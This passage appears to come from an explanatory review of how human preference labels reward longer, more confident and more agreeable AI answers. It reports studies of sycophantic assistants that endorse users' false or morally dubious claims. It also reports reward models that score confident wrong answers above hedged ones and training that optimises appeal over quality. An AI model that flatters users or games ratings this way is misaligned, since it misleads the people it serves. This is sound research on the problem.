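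Voters probably judge answers partly by the number of citations, without opening them, much as Anthropic's early raters preferred answers with dead links. But the figures don't prove it. An answer with more cited claims also makes more claims, and voters may have liked the additional information. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were related to the topic and could have been useful anyway. Voters also paid some attention to the sources. Answers that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often, apparently because its articles were too broad for the question or out of date.

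Hou and colleagues found that raters preferred answers with fewer citations, which seems to contradict the finding on citation numbers. The two analyses may differ because they held different things constant. Hou and colleagues also measured the diversity of citations, which is high when an answer spreads its citations over many sources and zero when it cites one source repeatedly, and raters preferred more diversity. For a given level of diversity, additional citations are largely repeats, which are tiresome to read. So both groups of voters may like answers that draw on more sources.

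Hou and colleagues found that annotators with doctoral training, judging a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. The annotators could also open the sources, but neither fact shows that they checked whether a source supported the claim, which takes much longer than noticing a missing reference.

### Experiments that change the length

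In all the voting data, length varies with content, the difficulty of the request and the assistant that wrote the answer. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to lengthen a text without adding content and see whether people rate it higher.

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) reports a randomised trial that tested whether length affects how people rate reviews of scientific papers. The researchers padded ten reviews with extra words but kept the underlying content the same. Evaluators gave the padded versions significantly higher quality scores than the originals. This is the clearest evidence that length alone can impress people, even those who know the subject. But each evaluator scored only one version of a review, and padding may be easier to spot when two answers appear side by side, as they do in most preference tasks.

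Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 compare ordinary answers with altered ones. Answers repeated three times lost more often than not, as did answers filled with unrelated detail. Answers produced by asking for more detail won. GPT-4 evidently responded to more than the number of words, but this doesn't show how human raters would react to subtler padding.

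In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested human raters on answers with deliberate flaws. The raters judged answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short. Raters have good reason to mark down an answer that leaves things out, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length itself. But it does suggest that raters notice missing detail more readily than false detail, or mind it more.

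The medium also affects how much raters prefer longer answers. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), some participants read AI answers and others listened to them. Both groups rated longer answers higher, but the effect was larger for text (4.92) than for audio (3.52), a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The information was the same in both formats, so it can't explain the difference alone. However, listeners can't skim, so a long answer takes them more time.

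Some researchers try to keep raters from favouring length by warning them in the instructions. In *When More Words Say Less* (2026), people chose which of two descriptions they would want if they couldn't see an image. The instructions warned them that a long description might contain less information than a short one. A developer could easily add the same warning to a labelling task, but it would help only raters who can tell which answer contains more information.

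It is well established that longer answers win more votes, and likely that padding can raise ratings in some settings, but nobody has shown how much of the advantage in ordinary chat comes from padding. Even careful studies can fail to separate length from quality. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared legal documents that an AI model had written at three intended levels of quality. The document meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell a preference for quality from a preference for length. The lawyers did not always pick the longer document, however, since that would have matched the intended order almost every time and they matched it in about 67% of their judgements.

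## Preference for confident answers

Unlike padding, which a good rater would ignore, confident wording can help readers. Someone who asks an assistant for the capital of Vanuatu has to decide whether to trust the reply or look it up. Phrases such as "I'm sure" and "I think" help with that decision if the assistant is right more often when it sounds sure. If the wording has no connection with accuracy, a confident tone leads people to believe false answers and a hesitant one leads them to doubt true ones. The text of the answers alone therefore doesn't show whether a rater who favours confident ones is doing a good job.

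In practice, hedging is a weak sign that a model's answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%. But about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

### Missed errors in assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues suspected that raters miss factual errors partly because of tone. To test this, they added hidden instructions to requests they gave five language models. One instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to be cautious, defensive and uncertain. Two more varied the complexity of the language, and some requests had no extra instruction. The models produced 1,500 answers, which were again summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

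One group of online workers scored the answers for overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. None of the workers saw the hidden instructions. An instruction about tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers marked errors in 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Hidden instruction | Marked factually wrong by workers | Marked factually wrong by the researchers |
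|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Workers marked the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at only about a tenth of that rate in assertive ones. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented the request. These figures exclude refusals, which made up 24% of the cautious answers and 3.5% of those without an extra instruction.

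The researchers had a hypothesis about tone and could see the tone of the answers they were marking, which may have biased them. Their percentages also correspond to only about 14 false answers out of 57 assertive ones and 6 out of 48 cautious ones, so the true error rates may not have differed. The main conclusion holds even if the rates were equal, because workers should then have marked the same share of both as false, and they marked less than a third as many assertive answers as cautious ones. Some of that gap could come from workers wrongly marking cautious answers as false, which would also be an effect of tone.

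Workers also missed repetition in assertive answers, marking 1.2% of them as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%. Since noticing repetition takes no outside knowledge, a confident tone may make people read less critically in general, though the researchers' figure comes from only about six answers.

Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the quality scores, because workers may have perceived good answers as more assertive. Workers also rated how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a good answer is usually more persuasive, so part of the correlation may come from the question's wording.

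The hidden instructions are better evidence about cause because the researchers chose the tone. Assertive answers scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and cautious answers scored lowest. But the instructions changed more than tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater could mark that answer down for its content rather than its tone.

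### Doubt and emphasis in preference labels

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets, including WebGPT and HH-RLHF, for phrases that express doubt, such as "maybe", and phrases that add emphasis, such as "I'm certain". Doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphasis was also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, plain text did better than either. Raters evidently disliked expressions of doubt but didn't reward emphatic certainty.

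The effect is small. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so these percentages imply that about 47% of the texts expressing doubt were chosen. The larger effect that Movva and colleagues found in HH-RLHF covers answers that deflect the request as well as those that express uncertainty.

Zhou and colleagues didn't hold accuracy constant, so the counts don't establish what they call a human bias against uncertainty. If hedged answers are wrong more often, as in *Wrong with Confidence*, careful raters should choose them less often.

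### Hedged answers and reward models

Accuracy is easier to hold constant with a reward model, because a researcher can score the same answer with and without a hedge. Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model trained on the four datasets. On questions about capital cities, plain replies had an average reward of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 5.89 gap between plain and hedged replies implies that raters should choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, but the human labels show no preference that strong. The test replies were little more than opening phrases such as "I think it's", so the scores may not apply to complete answers.

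In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence ratings to two copies of the same complete answer, one from 0 to 3 and the other from 7 to 10. Reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher rating above the other, even when the answer was originally the rejected one in a pair. This fits Zhou and colleagues' results, which also show a penalty for stated doubt. However, Leng and colleagues compared high confidence only with low confidence, not with an answer that had no rating.

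The problem persists in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the one that led a standard benchmark, RewardBench 2. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. In their view, a reward model that can do the task should rank the four possible answers in this order:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

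All five reward models generally scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. The benchmark leader scored the hedged version higher between 0.7% and 10% of the time, depending on the question set. The one exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time on one of the four sets. When only the correct answer was hedged, the reward models picked it 22.6 percentage points less often on average.

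On mathematics questions, four of the five reward models scored the direct version of an answer above the hedged one at least 99% of the time, even when they had failed to identify the correct answer. Identifying an answer as correct would be some reason to score it higher without a hedge, but the preference hardly depended on whether the models had done so.

Fein and colleagues largely removed the penalty for hedging by finding the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separates hedged answers from direct ones, then subtracting it. The average penalty fell from 22.6 points to about zero, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. This suggests that the penalty was not important for identifying good answers, though the benchmark may contain few hedged answers.

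This evidence does not prove that reward models penalize hedges because of human ratings. The penalty could also come from AI-generated labels or from the language models the reward models were built on.

### How users respond to hedges

A hedge is useful only if readers respond to it sensibly. In a trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw the opening words of an AI agent's reply and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on emphatic replies nearly 90% of the time and on plain ones about as often, but when a reply was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. People evidently read a plain statement as a confident one, so an assistant can mislead them just by leaving out a hedge.

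In a second game, players saw full answers to 50 questions and learned after each one whether they had decided correctly. When the wording always matched accuracy, they decided correctly 97% of the time. In another version, five wrong answers among the first 20 came with phrases such as "I'm sure", and players decided correctly on only 86% of the questions where the wording was reliable. Needless hedges on five correct answers had a less lasting effect, with players deciding correctly on 98% of the later questions.

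*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal probabilities that their answers were right with the confidence of people who had read explanations the models wrote. When one correct and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' probabilities were higher for the correct one 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the correct one 59% to 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

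Steyvers and colleagues then varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, they rated the correct answer higher 54% of the time, compared with 57% with only a phrase such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The participants estimated accuracy rather than choosing between answers, but a rater who wants a correct answer will presumably choose the one they find more believable.

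When the wording of answers matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence moved closer to the models' real accuracy, and they distinguished right from wrong answers better. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the responses where the wording already matched. The matching didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, though outside an experiment they could have looked it up.

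*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested what happens when hedges appear in the wrong places. In its puzzle task, a person describes a piece, and an AI model picks one and reports what it did. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges and asked whether they would accept each move. About 64% of the moves were wrong.

| What the AI's message contained | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
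|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Added description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

The third row shows the effect of accurate hedges, but the researchers placed them using the answer key, which no assistant would have. In the more realistic fourth row, 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, barely more than the 64% among all moves, so the hedges were almost no help in spotting wrong moves. When a correct move was hedged, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Overall, acceptance of correct moves fell from 79% to 60%. That drop wasn't statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that people become more cautious wherever they see a hedge.

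The form of the warning also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty for individual words or word fragments made users agree with the AI more often, but found no evidence that it helped them detect errors. A coarser cue led users to click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they treated the cue as a substitute for checking.

A developer therefore can't make an assistant honest just by rewarding hedges. InstructGPT's answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin was cautious but useless. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, cuts the reward by about 10% for each hedge beyond an allowance, because a model could otherwise raise its score by hedging everything.

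### When the rater can't check the answer

Suppose a rater has to choose between two answers about Vanuatu and has no way to look up its capital:

- Answer A: "I'm not certain, but I think it's Port Vila."
- Answer B: "The capital of Vanuatu is Luganville."

Answer A is true and B is false, but choosing B is not foolish. Take the error rates from *Wrong with Confidence*, so that unhedged answers are right 59.8% of the time and hedged ones 36.0%. If exactly one answer is right, and errors in the two are otherwise independent, the chance that it is B is

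(0.598 × 0.640) / (0.598 × 0.640 + 0.360 × 0.402) ≈ 0.73

A rater who always went by tone would be right in about 73% of such pairs, but wrong in this one. The label records that B beat A, but not that the rater didn't know the capital and went by tone. A reward model trained on this label learns to score the false answer higher.

Raters don't always prefer the more confident answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) reproduces a pair of answers from PRISM about the president of South Africa. The rater rejected "Jacob Zuma" and chose an answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions can change and recommended checking recent sources. The rater may have known who the president was, or may just have preferred the longer answer.

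Giving raters time to check facts would fix the label for Vanuatu, but it wouldn't make the labels a measure of honesty. If both answers named Port Vila and only one hedged, a rater with an atlas would reasonably choose the one without the hedge. But the hedged answer would be more honest if the assistant was only guessing, and the rater can't see how much the assistant knew. A single pair can't show whether the assistant meets Askell and colleagues' test of honesty, that stated confidence should match accuracy, because it takes many answers to see how often the assistant is right at each level of confidence.

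*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule that makes confidence depend on knowledge. The developer sets a threshold, τ (tau), and a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and "I don't know" earns zero. If the assistant has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − τ, so it should answer only when p is above τ. With τ at 0.85, an assistant that is 95% likely to be right gains 0.10 on average by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.25. If the scores came instead from raters who can't check answers and who favour unhedged statements, both assistants would do better to sound sure.

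The scoring rule requires an answer key, which open-ended requests don't have. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a simpler step, which is to add an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option and not penalise raters who use it. The developer could then send the Vanuatu pair to someone who can check an atlas, instead of recording a vote for Luganville.

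## Preference for answers that agree with the user

An assistant is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters a user who needs correcting. For example, it would be sycophantic to agree with a user who says antibiotics will cure their cold, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Agreeing with a user who says antibiotics won't cure their cold isn't sycophantic, because that user is right.

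A simple count of how often raters choose the more agreeable answer doesn't separate warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement. To separate them, researchers must decide whether the user is right, which is easy for a claim about colds and much harder for a user's account of a quarrel with their sister. Some agreement has nothing to do with facts. An assistant that writes a short email for a user who says they like short emails is following the user's request.

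Unwarranted agreement can please users while leaving them worse off, so a label that records their approval may not measure helpfulness. It also matters commercially, since sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

### Matching the user's beliefs in Anthropic's data

Much of the evidence that human labels reward sycophancy comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They had found that five assistants praised a text more when the user said they liked the text, and wanted to know whether preference labels could be a cause.

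They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as politeness, truthfulness and agreement with the user. A feature scored +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if there was no clear difference. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the rater's choice:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

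Here φ (phi) is a feature's score and α (alpha) is its weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in reward split into features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature had much influence on which answer raters preferred. An answer that differed from its rival in only one feature had at most about a 56% chance of being preferred, compared with 50% for identical answers. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. So when a user is wrong, contradicting them reduces the advantage a correct answer gets from being true.

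The result is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it seems, because GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", not whether the agreement was warranted. Giving a vegetarian a meatless recipe would have scored well. The regression held truthfulness constant, but only as far as GPT-4 could recognise it. Sharma and colleagues also combined the effects of agreeing with what the user stated and with what they implied, but reported the other features individually. This probably moved agreement up the ranking.

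### Choosing between a correction and a persuasive falsehood

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles too much causes arthritis, and wrote requests in which a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that argued convincingly for the user's view. Five people judged each pair, without internet access.

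Raters usually preferred the correction to the sycophantic answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those to which the model Claude 2 gave a higher probability of being true. The researchers deliberately made the test difficult by using a reward model to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts, so the falsehoods were more polished than most assistants would produce by chance.

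The test was too easy in one way, though, because the workers were judging replies to someone else's mistake. A user who is 80% sure that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis will think, before weighing the arguments, that an answer agreeing with them is 80% likely to be right. They therefore have a reason to prefer that answer even if they only want the truth, whereas a worker with no view on the question does not. People who hold a misconception would probably choose the agreeing answer more often than these workers did, and Arena's voters, who judge replies to their own messages, are often in that position.

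The researchers gave the reward model used to train Claude 2 a similar test, which also included short corrections that the crowdworkers never saw. When a correction came with no explanation, the model scored the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time. This may be partly because the model scores detailed answers higher. Corrections with an explanation usually outscored the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

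### Warranted and unwarranted agreement in three datasets

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the two kinds of agreement in real labels. They used HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries chose between four answers. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user had made at least one claim, which left 41,783.

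An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, first classified each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported by evidence, contested among experts, a matter of values or faith, or impossible to verify (such as "My boss yelled at me today"). It then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to an explicit endorsement. The scale also counts implied agreement. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and an answer that calls the science "complex and still debated" counts as agreement.

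For each dataset, the researchers took the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. They split each four-way choice in Community Alignment into pairs.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap in points | Equally agreeable | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 39.6% | 18,060 |
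| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 69.8% | 32,891 |

The most common result in every dataset was a tie. Without the ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment.

The gaps also depended on whether the user was right:

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
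|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where the user's claim is valid, as it should with a good rater. The 23.4-point preference for agreement with invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena stands out. To illustrate moral claims, the paper describes a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould until the tenant's daughter fell ill. The tenant plans to ruin the landlord's ratings using several accounts. Both a sycophantic answer and a better one sympathise, but only the better one points out that the plan would mean posting fake reviews.

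Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that raters generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. That seems right, but their data are less reassuring about whether labels measure helpfulness. They also examined pairs in which only one answer showed unwarranted agreement, which included failing to challenge a claim that needed correcting. If labels tracked helpfulness well, raters should usually reject that answer. By their figures, raters chose it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Those raters either didn't notice the problem or didn't mind it enough to choose the other answer.

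Chatbot Arena voters penalized answers that wrongly challenged a valid claim much more than answers that agreed with a false one. When only one answer in a pair wrongly challenged a valid claim, voters chose the other about 74% of the time. This makes sense if voters judge answers against their own beliefs, because someone who is right can recognize a mistaken challenge more easily than someone who is wrong can recognize mistaken agreement.

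All these figures depend on an AI judge. It matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test examples, but two other AI judges often disagreed with it about the preference data. The main judge found unwarranted agreement in 42.1% of answers, while the others found it in 32.2% and 30.6%. Agreement between judges on this question (kappa) ranged from 0.39 to 0.52. All three judges found that chosen answers were more agreeable on average in every dataset. If the main judge's errors were random, they would have pulled the win rates towards 50%, so raters' real preferences could be stronger than they appear.

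Preference data can also strongly favour answers that avoid unwarranted agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) analysed another dataset, in which 5.93% of chosen answers and 6.41% of rejected ones agreed with the user. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time.

### Why the way labels are collected matters

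Chatbot Arena's votes strongly favoured answers that agreed with users' invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's labels slightly disfavoured such answers. If preference labels had good convergent validity, different ways of collecting them would favour similar answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that raters in the two projects had different tasks. Arena voters may pick the answer they personally like, whereas annotators in a project about diverse values may think more about what a good answer would be. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had a third task, choosing the more helpful answer while acting as a user. If this explanation is right, Arena's votes are closer to a measure of approval, and a developer can change what a label measures by changing the rater's task.

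The effect of stakes also suggests that raters in the two datasets were making different judgements. As stakes went from low to high, the gap in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Raters who cared about the consequences of bad advice should behave more like those in HH-RLHF.

Users' openness to criticism mattered too. When Arena users made an invalid claim but seemed willing to hear criticism, the less agreeable answer led by 3.5 points. When they made a valid claim and seemed to want validation, the more agreeable answer led by 21.8 points. Voters had usually written the message themselves, so they may have rewarded the kind of reply they wanted.

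However, the datasets differ in their requests, answers and raters. The two answers in a Chatbot Arena comparison usually came from different models, which may have differed in many ways besides agreement. The comparison for moral claims is also imprecise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues published a result for any category with more than 100 comparisons. If about half of 100 comparisons were ties, the margin of error would be about ±13 points.

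Community Alignment's annotators did not resist agreement everywhere. For invalid factual claims, the gap among United States annotators was 10.1 points in favour of agreement, based on 375 comparisons. To isolate the effect of the rater's task, researchers would need to give the same pairs of answers to people working under each set of instructions.

### How people rate an AI that takes their side

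Preference datasets show which answers raters preferred, but not how the answers affected the person who asked. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured both ratings and the effects of advice in three experiments with 2,405 people (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026).

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either supported or criticised the poster's actions. In the other experiment, 800 people chatted with an AI model about a conflict from their own lives. The table compares people who got support with those who got criticism.

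| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | +25% | −10% |

Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the supportive AI more and often described it as objective or fair. In their messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

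A developer who used the quality ratings as labels would reward the reply that made people less willing to apologise. In the imagined conflicts, this looks like a failure of validity, because independent readers had already decided that the person was in the wrong. The real conflicts are harder to interpret because nobody heard the other side, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiment also measured only what people said they were willing to do.

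Cheng and colleagues compared supportive replies with critical ones, so participants may have liked the support, disliked the criticism, or both. The researchers had considered a neutral reply, but found that people often took neutrality as approval.

### Is it the agreement or the tone?

An assistant that disagrees with people may also sound colder, and people may rate it lower for that. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four personas. They told the model to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful (objective), to be supportive and disagree very gently (soft-sycophantic), or to agree even if that made its answers less accurate (hard-sycophantic). The default persona had no special instructions.

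One study tested personas on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them using feedback from one persona, and an AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5.

| Persona | Correct after repeated pressure | Average improvement in emails |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.32 |
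| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.24 |

Another 200 people talked with one of the personas about policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, the objective persona averaged lower than the default for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). It also scored lower than all three others for respect. The two sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the default on any of these measures.

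These results don't show that people prefer false answers. The accuracy figures come from trivia questions that the participants never saw, and the question of whether everyone should work four days a week has no agreed correct answer. A different group of people wrote the emails, and those who got feedback from the more agreeable personas didn't write detectably worse ones. The emails were simple, though, and a harder task might have revealed a difference.

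It is less clear why participants disliked the objective persona. It was instructed to point out problems in people's reasoning, which can be irritating even when done politely. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their personas differed in both tone and agreement, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

Two other studies suggest that tone is not the whole explanation. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, some participants read warm, informal replies and others read neutral, machine-like ones. If people had disliked the critical reply because it sounded cold, a warmer version should have earned higher ratings. Style had no significant effect on perceived quality or on willingness to repair the relationship. It did affect trust in the AI's integrity, where supportive replies had a smaller advantage over critical ones when the style was warm. A small effect of warmth on quality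 ratings is still possible, because the experiment had only about 200 people in each group.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared three versions of an AI model that had identical instructions about tone and format. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Five hundred people briefly discussed a personal problem with each version, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The affirming version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third it would have received in an even split.

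People who picked the affirming version were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the affirming version scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for making people feel valued, but not for practical information.

This is the clearest evidence in these studies that people can choose an assistant for reasons other than the quality of its advice, but those reasons may still be relevant to helpfulness. In its early instructions, Anthropic told raters that someone in a difficult situation might need empathy, and a person who feels understood has received something of value. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants also described their conversations with the affirming version as more helpful. A developer who wants labels to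 measure good advice would need to ask raters about the advice separately.

The versions may not have sounded exactly alike, despite their shared instructions. The researchers used an extra step to remove validating language from the neutral version's answers, which may also have removed some warmth.

### When agreement looks like evidence

People may also favour an assistant that agrees with them because it seems to confirm what they believe. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested how this can mislead someone who reasons well. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three are even. In each round, participants stated their best guess and the AI model showed them another sequence.

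Suppose a participant thinks two rules are equally likely, "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers", and the AI shows them 8-10-12. If the AI picked the sequence at random from those the true rule allows, 8-10-12 might be 20 times more likely under the narrow rule than under the broad one. The participant's confidence in the narrow rule should then rise from 50% to about 95%. But if the AI chose 8-10-12 to fit the guess the participant had just typed, it would have shown that sequence whichever rule was true. In that case the sequence is not evidence for either rule, and the participant's confidence should stay at 50%.

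Of the participants who used an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. More people dropped out of the random group, which may have affected its success rate, but the difference is large. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses.

Batista and Griffiths didn't ask anyone to rate or compare answers, so their experiment doesn't show that this effect changes preference labels. But a user who leaves a conversation more certain of a false belief would see good reason to give the assistant a thumbs-up for accuracy.

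### How much agreement people reward

Ibrahim and colleagues found that people favoured an affirming assistant, while Naveed and Fain found that extra sycophancy did not increase approval. The most likely explanation is that the studies used different baselines. Naveed and Fain's default persona already sided with users on 72% to 80% of opinion questions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had removed agreement from their neutral version. People may prefer an assistant that agrees with them about as much as chatbots normally do, and care little about agreement beyond that. However, Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per persona in the discussion study, so they could have missed a modest increase in approval.

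The preference for agreement also looks stronger in the experiments than in existing datasets. The experiments compared clearly supportive answers with neutral or critical ones, often about a person's own life. In the datasets, the two answers were often equally agreeable, and raters could choose between them on many other grounds. The preference could therefore be weak on average but strong in conversations where someone wants to hear that they are right.

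The most useful evidence on factual mistakes would come from asking people who hold a false belief, such as the user who expects antibiotics to cure a cold, to choose between an answer that agrees with them and an equally friendly and detailed correction. That evidence is still missing. Sharma and colleagues tested people who did not necessarily hold the misconceptions, and the experiments with real users dealt with personal conflicts and policy opinions.

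## How training on preference labels changes what they measure

Training uses raters' labels on existing answers to produce new answers that score higher than most of the ones the raters saw. Labels that are a fair guide to helpfulness among ordinary answers can therefore be a poor guide once a model has been trained to produce answers that get favorable labels.

Something similar could happen at the driving school. At first the stars reflect teaching skill fairly well, because pupils like instructors who teach them to drive. Then the owner starts paying a bonus for high ratings. Becoming a better teacher takes years, but an instructor can earn more stars next week by avoiding difficult junctions and praising every attempt at parking. A year later the ratings are higher but reflect teaching skill less accurately. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being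 a good measure when it becomes a target.

### Picking the answer with the highest score

Suppose the score a rater gives an answer is

score = quality + appeal

where appeal is whatever pleases the rater without helping the user. Let quality and appeal vary independently, each along a bell curve with an average of zero, and let quality have a standard deviation of 1. An assistant writes 1,000 answers to one request, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that score is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the share of it that comes from quality is

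variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of appeal)

The table shows what happens as appeal varies more from answer to answer.

| Standard deviation of appeal | Quality of the winner | Appeal of the winner | Correlation of score and quality, all answers | Correlation of score and quality, top 1% of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
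| 2 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

When appeal varies half as much as quality, most of the winning score comes from quality, but when appeal varies twice as much, four-fifths comes from appeal. The score is also a less reliable guide to quality among the highest-scoring answers. When quality and appeal vary equally, the score's correlation with quality is 0.71 across all answers but only 0.30 among the top 1%. Those answers all have high scores, so any with lower quality must have more appeal.

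Assistants may move down this table as they improve. For example, once nearly every answer correctly names the capital of Vanuatu, the answers differ little in accuracy but can still differ in charm.

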